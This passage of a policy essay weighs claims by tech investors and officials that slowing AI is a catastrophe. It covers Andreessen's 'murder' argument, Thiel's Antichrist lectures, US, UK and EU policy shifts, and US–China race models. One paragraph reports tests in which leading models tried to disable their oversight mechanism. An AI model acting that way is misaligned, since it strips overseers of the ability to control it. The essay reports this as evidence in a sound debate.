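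Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will prevent many deaths, for example from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war.
2. Any slowing of AI postpones the systems that would prevent them.
3. So any slowing of AI means that some people die who would have lived.
4. To block the means of saving people, knowing that some will die as a result, is a form of murder.
5. So slowing AI is a form of murder.

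The first premise is plausible. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and driverless cars from the American company Waymo have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own published research.

The second premise treats AI as a single technology that advances at one speed. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, trained for less than two weeks on a modest cluster of chips. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would not have affected AlphaFold or driverless cars. Since then, scientists have made more use of general-purpose models to write code, search the literature and suggest experiments, so a halt to the most capable models would slow some of that work.

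How many deaths would follow depends on what is holding medicine up. If the scarce thing is ideas for new drugs, a six-month delay in AI could delay every later cure by about six months, even though each drug takes many years to reach patients. If promising drugs are already waiting for money, volunteers and laboratory time, more ideas would only lengthen the queue, and the same delay might cost very little. (Attempts to calculate the lives lost have to assume an answer to this.)

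The word "any" is also too strong. If a company holds back a medical chatbot for a month because it sometimes recommends a fatal dose, the delay slows AI and saves lives.

The fourth premise depends on the difference between killing people and letting them die. Most people think that someone who fails to give money to a hospital has done less wrong than a poisoner, even if a patient dies in each case. Andreessen can reply that regulators stop others from helping, like a man who grabs a lifebelt before it reaches a drowning swimmer. That man is much closer to a killer than a passer-by who didn't throw one.

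The reason for a delay matters in judging whoever causes it. Police who close a bridge because they think it may collapse will delay ambulances, and a patient may die on the longer route. Nobody would call this murder if the police had good grounds for their fear, and if they were careless with the evidence, the charge would be negligence. Drug regulators are in a similar position whenever they make a company finish its trials. Critics have long argued that some of these delays kill more people than they save. They may be right about particular drugs, but they can show it only by counting both the deaths a delay causes and the deaths it prevents.

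Andreessen does not count deaths that AI might cause. In June he had written that he thought AI would not set out to kill humanity because it isn't alive and so has no goals, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. But software can kill without being alive. In 2018 and 2019, a faulty automatic control system on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed two airliners into dives, and 346 people died. A system can also behave as though it had a goal without being alive. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research reported that several leading models, given a task and an obstacle in a contrived setting, sometimes tried to disable the mechanism meant to oversee them. Those tests don't show that AI will kill anyone, but they partly answer his fair complaint that the fear of AI had produced no testable hypotheses.

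He also concedes that terrorists may use AI, and mentions bioweapons, so even by his own account the number of deaths is not zero.

He also can't leave these deaths out by appealing to the difference between killing and letting die. If that difference is real, deaths from a dangerous product weigh more than deaths from a late one, because releasing the product is an act. Otherwise, they weigh the same. Either way, a developer who releases a system too early can be as guilty as a regulator who holds one back too long.

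The lives-lost argument keeps much of its force without the word "murder". Delay has victims, and politicians are likely to neglect them because nobody can name them. This does not show that delay would be an existential catastrophe, but it gives anyone who proposes a delay a reason to keep it short and exempt medical research.

### Thiel's world state

Peter Thiel has complained for years that progress has stalled almost everywhere outside computing. In June 2025 he told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the alternative to trying AI was total stagnation. He did not expect AI to solve everything, but he saw little progress elsewhere.

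In the same interview, Thiel connected fear of catastrophe with tyranny. He said that when people worry about existential risks, their default solution is "one-world governance", so someone who wanted to rule the world would do well to "talk about Armageddon nonstop". The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him, quotes both remarks with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel asked people who talk about existential risks to also consider "another type of a bad singularity", a worldwide totalitarian state.

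In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before its end. Reuters, the Guardian and the Washington Post obtained transcripts, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* Thiel said the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in Newton's time but in this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples of the type were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research whose work Thiel had once funded, according to Gizmodo. Yudkowsky replied, in a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief.

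Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and Italian politicians complained (Bove, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, 2026). He also wrote two essays for the religious magazine First Things, the second with Sam Wolfe in July 2026. Lichtenberg explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) that the essay's Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety and builds matching regulations across the world. Thiel casts activists and safety researchers as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who serve him without knowing it.

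Without the theology, the argument is that fear of disaster makes people ask for protection. Because the dangers cross borders, the protection has to be global, and a global body strong enough to enforce its rules becomes a world government. Such a government has no rivals to defeat it and its subjects have nowhere to flee, so if it turns tyrannical, it may stay that way.

Peter Thiel's argument in his Antichrist lectures comes closer than other statements by investors and company leaders to claiming that caution is an existential risk in the technical sense, because permanent tyranny would meet the definition. In its most reasonable form, his complaint is that there are two great dangers, Armageddon and world government, and that people fear only the first. He had been working towards this argument for some time. Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, advertised a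 February 2024 interview with him as covering "the one existential risk" that he thought people were overlooking. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) treats the lectures sympathetically, as a libertarian warning about government overreach.

Bostrom drew this connection in a 2019 paper, where he argued that if some future technology made mass destruction very easy, only extremely effective policing and global governance might contain it.

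But a limited safety rule doesn't need a world state. One country can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results and pay for any harm it causes. Other countries can copy the rule or ignore it. Countries can also make an agreement without creating a government above them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants since the middle of the last century, and it has no army or power to tax. States can leave such agreements, as North Korea did in 2003 when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

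Thiel could reply that limited rules won't satisfy people who expect extinction. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, and he wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips in a few buildings, so inspectors could probably find it today without watching every computer, which Andreessen assumed they would have to do. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less hardware. A ban lasting decades would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and might eventually require the surveillance Thiel fears.

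Suppose a national testing law has a one-in-five chance of growing into a powerful global regulator, such a regulator has a one-in-five chance of becoming a world government, and a world government has a one-in-five chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The testing law then has a 0.8% chance of leading to permanent tyranny through these steps. A strict worldwide ban starts with the global regulator in place, so its chance is 4%. These invented chances are probably much too high for a testing law, but they illustrate why the objection is stronger against stricter restraints.

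Andreessen argued in June 2023 that restrictions do not stay limited, writing that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy" but "an inevitability". His evidence was social media, where he had watched demands to remove harmful posts grow for a decade. That pressure has since partly reversed. X, formerly Twitter, loosened its rules after Elon Musk bought it, and in January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and allowed more kinds of speech. Social media therefore shows that restrictions can spread, but also that they can shrink when owners and governments change.

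Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theology also shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with people who see its author as a servant of the Antichrist. The same problem arises with people who take the word "murder" literally.

### Huang and Karp on doom and competition

On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, Huang said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He thought these stories were frightening people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

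If he is right, warnings about AI increase the transition risk, because they leave developers with less money to make their systems safe. The evidence so far is against him. Investment in AI grew enormously between 2023 and 2025 while prominent people were giving those warnings, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investment might have grown even faster with fewer warnings. But the warnings also persuaded many researchers to work on safety, so they probably increased the effort that went into it.

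Huang has also linked caution to competition with China. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and contrasted its cheap energy with Western cynicism and regulation. In a softer statement Nvidia issued soon after, he said China was only just behind the United States and that America had to win by racing ahead. This is a modest domination claim, because it is about which country leads an industry.

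Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, concedes more to advocates of caution than Andreessen or Huang does. He told CNBC in June 2025 that he considered AI dangerous and that either the United States or China would win. Unlike Andreessen, he can accept that the transition risk is well above zero, as long as he believes that losing would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. An agreement between the two countries could change that comparison.

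### Money and motives

All of these men stand to gain if governments leave AI alone. Andreessen acknowledges this at the end of his essay on a16z's website, writing that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. A critic writes in Disconnect that the firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and turned to AI when that boom collapsed. Huang's company sells the chips used to run AI. Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who would constrain Thiel's portfolio.

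Andreessen and Thiel have also had political influence. Andreessen was a star guest at a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in October 2023, according to Axios. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and began with more than $100 million in commitments. Thiel was an early backer of Donald Trump and paid for much of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign.

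Andreessen makes the opposite charge against people who want regulation. He borrows an economist's story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol of the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it let them sell illegal liquor at high prices. Andreessen compares sincere safety advocates to the Baptists. His bootleggers are executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and researchers whose salaries depend on public alarm. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. Huang has similarly said that companies that ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest.

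Some evidence supports the charge. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, and a licensing requirement might well have kept out smaller competitors. But in 2024 OpenAI and Andreessen's firm both opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding safety rules. The governor vetoed the bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so exempted nearly every start-up. Because of that exemption, it would probably have done little to protect large companies from small competitors, although a company that builds on a large developer's model could still have suffered if the developer became more reluctant to share it.

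Interests are a good reason to check claims that outsiders cannot easily verify, such as an investor's estimate of what a rule would cost or a laboratory's account of how dangerous its unreleased model is. They don't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The murder argument leaves out the deaths AI might cause, and it would still do so if its author had no stake in AI. Interests can also follow from beliefs, since someone convinced that AI will save lives has a good reason to invest in it. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's theology may be sincere.

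Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, but a few paragraphs later he does impugn them and compares believers in AI risk to an apocalypse cult. If that comparison counts against a view, it would count more against Thiel, who reasons openly from biblical prophecy, than against the safety researchers.

Public statements are good evidence that some of the richest people in technology have opposed caution and have kept doing so. On the first day of 2026, for example, Andreessen's firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) discussion of the manifesto. But these statements don't reliably show what the industry as a whole believes, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement about extinction.

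In their best-known essays, lectures and interviews on the subject, none of these men estimated how likely caution was to end in permanent stagnation or tyranny, or how long a slowdown would have to last to become dangerous. Without these estimates, even a reader who trusts them cannot tell whether they would object more to a six-month pause than to a 5% chance of extinction.

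## How government AI policy came to present caution as a danger

Governments have to be more specific than investors, because in official documents they usually name a danger and tell someone what to do about it. Between 2023 and 2025, the main worry of US officials shifted from AI doing great harm, under President Joe Biden, to rules against such harm making the country lose its lead, under Donald Trump. Britain and the European Union moved partly in the same direction, for their own reasons.

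### The warnings of 2023

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because their makers failed to control them. They did not mention extinction or promise to slow AI development, and they asked for rules that were "pro-innovation and proportionate".

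Two days before the summit, Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a set of instructions to federal agencies. He was concerned about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, but also about models that could help amateurs make biological weapons or could escape human control by deceiving people. Any company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government about its plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the main threshold in about twelve days, had to report those too.

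Biden's requirements were milder than even a safety test that a model must pass before release. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and they did not have to stop if a test went badly. Biden also wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", and he considered inventing good safeguards part of leading.

### Barriers and hand-wringing

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a general order numbered 14148 (CounselStack). Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he explained that he wanted to remove "barriers to American AI innovation" and to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to write an action plan within 180 days. In the two-page order, he did not name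 a project that Biden's rules had stopped or estimate what the rules had cost, and the only fault in AI systems he mentioned was ideological bias.

Vice President J.D. Vance said much more on 11 February, at the Paris summit in the series begun at Bletchley. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and complained that small firms were blocking European users to avoid the cost of complying with EU privacy law.

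Parts of the speech come close to the stagnation claim. Vance said AI offered a new industrial revolution, but it would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators. He also said that if America held itself back, it would alter both its economy and "the very future of the project" that its founders began. The word "never" implies permanence, but Vance was talking about an industrial revolution and the future of one republic, and he did not explain why a rule that deters investors in 2025 would still deter them in 2075. Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, although an executive order is about the easiest kind of rule to undo, and a treaty or an EU law would take much longer.

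Vance added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but the United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement in Paris, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain also declined to sign, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, the AI Security Institute. *Computing* took this as a hint that the government would look to "unfettered innovation" for growth. The government described a more modest change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change".

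Later that month Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also said of the government's plans for AI-led growth that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is close to the opposite of Vance's argument, because it makes caution a condition of growth. Britain dropped the word "safety" but did not call caution a danger, and the institute's current page still gives its mission as understanding the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them (UK government, *AI Security Institute*).

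### The race and the states

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, in July 2025. At the front of the plan, Trump writes that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its web page for the plan, the White House describes a race that will bring "a new era of human flourishing" if America wins. It presents defeat as the danger, but does not suggest there that defeat would be irreversible.

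The plan also includes some precautions. A summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists research on interpretability (how models work inside), tests of what models can do, and measures against engineered diseases (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*). Safety researchers had asked for all of these. The administration objected mainly to rules that would bind companies and was willing to pay for some of the science behind such rules.

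American states had meanwhile begun to pass their own AI laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI in a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That vote overstates the opposition, since even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the law firm DLA Piper points out in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) that members of both parties and several governors had criticized such proposals, and that another attempt failed that autumn. The fear of overregulation was much stronger in the White House than in Congress.

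Trump then acted alone, and on 11 December 2025 he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The industry showed little sign of paralysis while Biden's order was in force. Nvidia's revenue, for example, more than doubled in the financial year that ended six days after Trump revoked the order. Opponents of the order could more plausibly say they feared it might lead to stricter rules.

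In the executive order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump says that state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and reach beyond state borders. He also says a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results. Under the order, as Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order* summarizes it, federal officials would identify burdensome state laws, challenge them in court, withhold some funding from those states and work towards a federal rule that overrides those laws. States would keep their powers over child safety, data centres and their own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*.

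### Europe's version

In Europe the argument was mostly about productivity. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on competitiveness for the European Commission in September 2024. He said that the EU had largely missed the digital revolution, and blamed small and fragmented markets, a lack of investment and the many rules that burden technology companies.

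Draghi called this "an existential challenge". He meant that a union too poor to provide prosperity, peace and democracy would lose its reason to exist. This is a serious warning about an institution, but it does not describe an existential risk in the philosophers' sense, because humanity could flourish without the European Union. His main remedy was investment of at least €750 billion a year, rather than deregulation.

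A year later Draghi proposed pausing part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, until people better understood its drawbacks. That part covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. His reasoning was also precautionary, but he applied it to an untested law rather than to AI.

The EU later postponed those duties in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. Duties due in August 2026 now start in December 2027, and those due in August 2027 now start in August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that complying would cost too much. The law also adds bans, including one on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

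### The dangers compared

| Document | Danger named | Whose danger | Presented as permanent? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, fraud, discrimination | Mainly Americans | No | Makes developers of the largest models report plans and test results |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm from AI | Everyone | No | Commits governments to joint research and further talks |
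| Draghi report, September 2024 | Low productivity, partly because of regulation | The EU | Partly: the EU could lose its reason to exist | Recommends investment and simpler rules |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Barriers to American leadership | The United States | No | Orders a review of Biden's measures and an action plan |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Overregulation; authoritarian rivals | The United States and its partners | Partly: a new industrial revolution would "never" happen | Announces policy, with no legal force |
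| Renaming of the UK institute, February 2025 | Crime and threats to national security that involve AI | Britain and its allies | No | Changes the name and adds a criminal misuse team |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Losing the race for dominance | The United States | No | Sets out more than 90 federal actions |
| Moratorium on state laws, rejected July 2025 | A patchwork of state rules | American developers | No | Would have blocked most state AI rules for up to ten years |
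| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Costly or biased state rules that weaken American leadership | The United States, especially start-ups | No | Starts lawsuits, limits funding and seeks a federal override |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, in force July 2026 | Compliance costs and missing standards | European companies and regulators | No | Postpones high-risk duties and adds bans |

In seven of the ten documents, politicians or officials named lost competitiveness, a lost lead or the cost of rules as the danger. In the other three, they named harm from AI. Nobody claimed that caution would deprive humanity of its long-term potential. The philosophical argument against relinquishment therefore plays no visible part in the official case for speed, though ten documents are a small sample and officials may believe things they would not put in an order.

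### Brakes in the autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of other leading companies publicly agreed. The next day, in Ireland, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". His main argument was that "whoever wins with AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also said winning would help to deal with the risks.

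On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him comparing fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. He said that people calling for brakes wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

Three days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and that no one could enforce it in court. An audit is a precaution, so Trump did not treat all caution as harmful, but he was much more hostile to precautions that a government could enforce.

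Trump kept to this position in November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that people must manage its bad elements carefully. He then told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

Three days earlier, his own Commerce Department had tightened the rules on who may use advanced American chips. China already faced limits on buying them, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad. The new rule restricts this remote access to keep those companies from training their best models that way, as the Associated Press explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

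The export controls are meant to slow AI development in China, a country of 1.4 billion people. If Andreessen is right that any deceleration of AI causes deaths, then the controls do too, since a cure found in Shanghai would also work in Chicago. American officials don't discuss the controls in those terms. They object to slowing American AI while deliberately slowing Chinese AI. The controls make sense under the domination claim but are hard to reconcile with the lives-lost claim.

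### The domination claim with China as the rival

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is too short to be an argument, but one can supply the missing steps.

1. If the United States slows its AI development, it will lose its lead to China.
2. Whoever reaches the most advanced AI first will hold power over everyone else for good.
3. Permanent Chinese dominance would waste most of what humanity could achieve.
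4. The chance of this is greater than the danger that slowing down would avoid.
5. So slowing down is the larger existential risk.

Trump has stated the first step and hinted at the second. He has not defended the third or fourth, both of which are needed to show that a loss for America would be an existential catastrophe for humanity.

#### The size of the lead

Trump says America's lead over China in AI is large. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If that still held, a three-month American pause would leave a lead of four months even if China did not slow down, and a six-month pause would leave a lead of one month. A two-year pause would almost certainly lose the lead. Chinese developers who learn by studying American models could catch up quickly during a pause, but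 would find it harder to move past those models because they would have nobody left to copy.

A large lead would therefore be a reason for the United States to allow itself some caution, so it is odd that Trump offers it as a reason to refuse any. His argument would be stronger if he said the lead was fragile. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the United States as ahead in capital and computing power, and China as ahead in open-source models, power generation and the use of AI in industry and government. Without the advantage in chips, the race would be much closer.

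Smuggling has been eroding that advantage. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Jensen Huang told Congress at the start of December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. If that figure is roughly right, requiring exporters to check their customers might protect the lead better than having no rule on testing models.

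Months could matter a great deal, however, if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds from December 2026, puts this possibility at the heart of the American debate on technology controls. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a developer's capability, x, grows in proportion to its own square, because a better system speeds up the research that improves it:

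dx/dt = kx², so x = 1/(k(T − t))

T is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. Nothing real would get that far, since shortages of chips, electricity and laboratory time would slow it down first. If a rival follows the same path L months behind, then

leader's capability / rival's capability = 1 + L/(T − t)

With a seven-month lag, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as its rival a year before T, and 8 times as capable a month before. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. The growing ratio gives people who fear China a good reason to care about small delays. But in this model the rival still reaches every level seven months after the leader, unless the leader uses those months to stop it.

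#### Whether the first keeps its power

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and to Bessemer steel, which could be made cheaply in bulk. Both came from Britain, and by 1890 the United States made more steel than Britain did. Individual companies have lost their lead even faster. London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance speech on AI* notes that Intel turned down the chance to supply chips for the first iPhone, and that Apple went on to sell more than two billion iPhones. It warns Americans against believing that their leadership in technology is unassailable.

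Military technology is a closer comparison, since it can be used to prevent others from catching up. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It did not use those four years to disarm its rival, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders did not want another war. AI might be different, because a sufficiently advanced system could perhaps disable an enemy's weapons without killing anyone and then watch everyone for signs of resistance. That would make domination easier to achieve and maintain. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a prediction about machines that do not yet exist, and the Action Plan gives no argument for it.

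If the prediction is correct, it is alarming no matter who wins. Trump wants the United States to have "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which would resemble the world state that Thiel fears if it lasted forever. Many people would still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, with good reason, because Americans can vote their leaders out and criticize them in public. But those protections might not survive if a president or a company controlled a system that no court or army could resist.

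The fact that China is now a dictatorship is not enough to support the third step of the argument. China has changed enormously since Mao Zedong died in 1976, and anyone predicting that it will never change again would need to explain how AI would prevent further change.

#### Whether a race makes AI more dangerous

A developer that fears losing has a reason to test less and release sooner. If its system then escapes control, the damage may not stop at a border, so both countries share the risk whichever of them caused it. The total existential risk under a policy is

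R = t + (1 − t) × w × q

where t is the transition risk, w is the chance that China wins if the transition goes safely, and q is the chance that a Chinese victory leads to an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a race means a transition risk of 10%. If America slows down alone, the risk falls to 7% but China's chance of winning doubles. If both slow down, the risk falls to 5% and the odds of winning stay where they were. All of these numbers are invented.

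| Policy | t | w | R if q is 1% | R if q is 10% | R if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 20% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 19.0% |
| America slows alone | 7% | 40% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| Both slow | 5% | 20% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.5% |

On these figures, slowing alone is safer than racing when q is below about 16%. Above that, the domination claim holds, and America should race unless it can get an agreement to slow down jointly. A joint slowdown is safest in every column. Someone who thinks the transition risk is almost zero would reject the whole table. The formula also omits the danger from an American victory, and including it would make racing look worse.

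The race with China has already affected the argument about precautions in Washington, because Trump cites the American lead as his reason for refusing to slow AI development. That doesn't show that any laboratory has dropped a particular test. A safe lead can also allow more caution. Some people who worry about AI support the chip controls because they hope American companies will feel able to take more time if China is further behind.

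#### Whether the two countries could agree

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called the latter simply a dialogue on AI.

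Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, planned to meet a Chinese vice premier in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency line. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that earlier talks had produced few tangible results. An emergency line also does not slow either side's AI development. Trump had ruled out closer cooperation in September, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

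Chips are the main obstacle to a joint limit on AI with China. American officials say the export controls are not open to negotiation, and Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that the controls are the key obstacle to China's progress in AI. China would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it in second place. A deal might have to offer it something in return, such as access to chips under inspection, but after the smuggling scandal it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that.

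Chinese officials say that they want specialized AI for industry rather than an all-powerful superintelligence, and that America's largely unregulated companies are the existential threat to the global order. This position suits China's interests because it makes America, the leader in AI, look reckless, but it fits poorly with Chinese companies' own plans. The founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and the head of Alibaba has talked about building superintelligence. Negotiators could still test the government's position by asking it to accept limits on the largest training runs, which need so many chips and so much power that they are hard to hide.

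No agreement to slow down exists, and neither government has publicly proposed one. One may never be reached, but a unilateral American slowdown is not the only alternative to a race.

### What the documents show about influence

Some official wording resembles the investors' own. In Paris, Vance promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech", and in 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had called their political agenda "Little Tech". He also warned that large companies ask for safety rules to protect their own position, which was Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. A month later Vance spoke at a conference on "American dynamism" run by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. According to the transcript at the American Presidency Project, he said that Americans should "seek to dominate" new technologies and that he supposed most of his audience agreed.

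Several officials also have personal connections to Thiel or Andreessen. Before he entered politics, Vance worked for an investment firm that Thiel had co-founded. Two of the three signatories listed in a copy of the Action Plan posted by Chiang also had ties to Thiel. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been chief of staff at Thiel's investment company, and David Sacks had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Sacks was also a host of the *All-In* podcast, which co-hosted the event where the government released the plan, according to Wikwiand's *AI Action Plan*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen's firm.

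This evidence makes influence likely, but it can't show how much the documents would have differed without it. People who agree tend to work together and use the same words. Trump was talking about American "energy dominance" in 2017, five years before effective accelerationism existed. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the think tank R Street praised the Paris speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", a phrase libertarians had used about the internet for at least a decade. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump would probably have done so whoever advised him. The company leaders who welcomed the Action Plan, in statements collected by the American Presidency Project, may have shaped it or simply liked it.

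The official documents contain none of the movement's thermodynamics and nothing about spreading intelligence to the stars. Unlike Jezos, Vance promised that AI "will never replace human beings". If officials took anything from the accelerationists, it was probably their dislike of regulation, which many politicians already shared, rather than their theory of why growth matters.

Journalists have described influence on chip policy more directly. Business Standard reports that Huang played an outsized role in the White House's approach to China and AI. He argued for selling American chips to China, saying that China would come to depend on them, and GZERO Media notes that the administration long resisted tougher export rules. It tightened them in November 2026, days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated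 him before the end of the month. Comparable evidence for the orders and speeches on safety rules would have to come from the people who wrote them, early drafts or meeting records.

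## The philosophical argument that forgoing AI would be an existential catastrophe

Accelerationists usually state the stagnation claim as a slogan, such as "grow or die", and leave out the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Humanity's long-term potential depends on advanced AI.
2. Caution would stop people from building advanced AI.
3. It would stop them for good.
4. A permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential is an existential catastrophe.
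5. This outcome is likelier than an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

If steps 1 to 4 are true, caution is an existential risk, and if step 5 is also true, caution is a greater existential risk than AI.

A reader who is unsure about the steps can multiply their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that humanity needs advanced AI to fulfil its potential, a 20% chance that caution halts AI development everywhere, and a 5% chance that such a halt never ends. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.6%, so step 5 would hold only if the transition risk were below 0.6%. Andreessen would still accept step 5, because he thinks AI cannot cause extinction, but someone who puts the transition risk at 1% would have to reject it.

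### What humanity could do without AI

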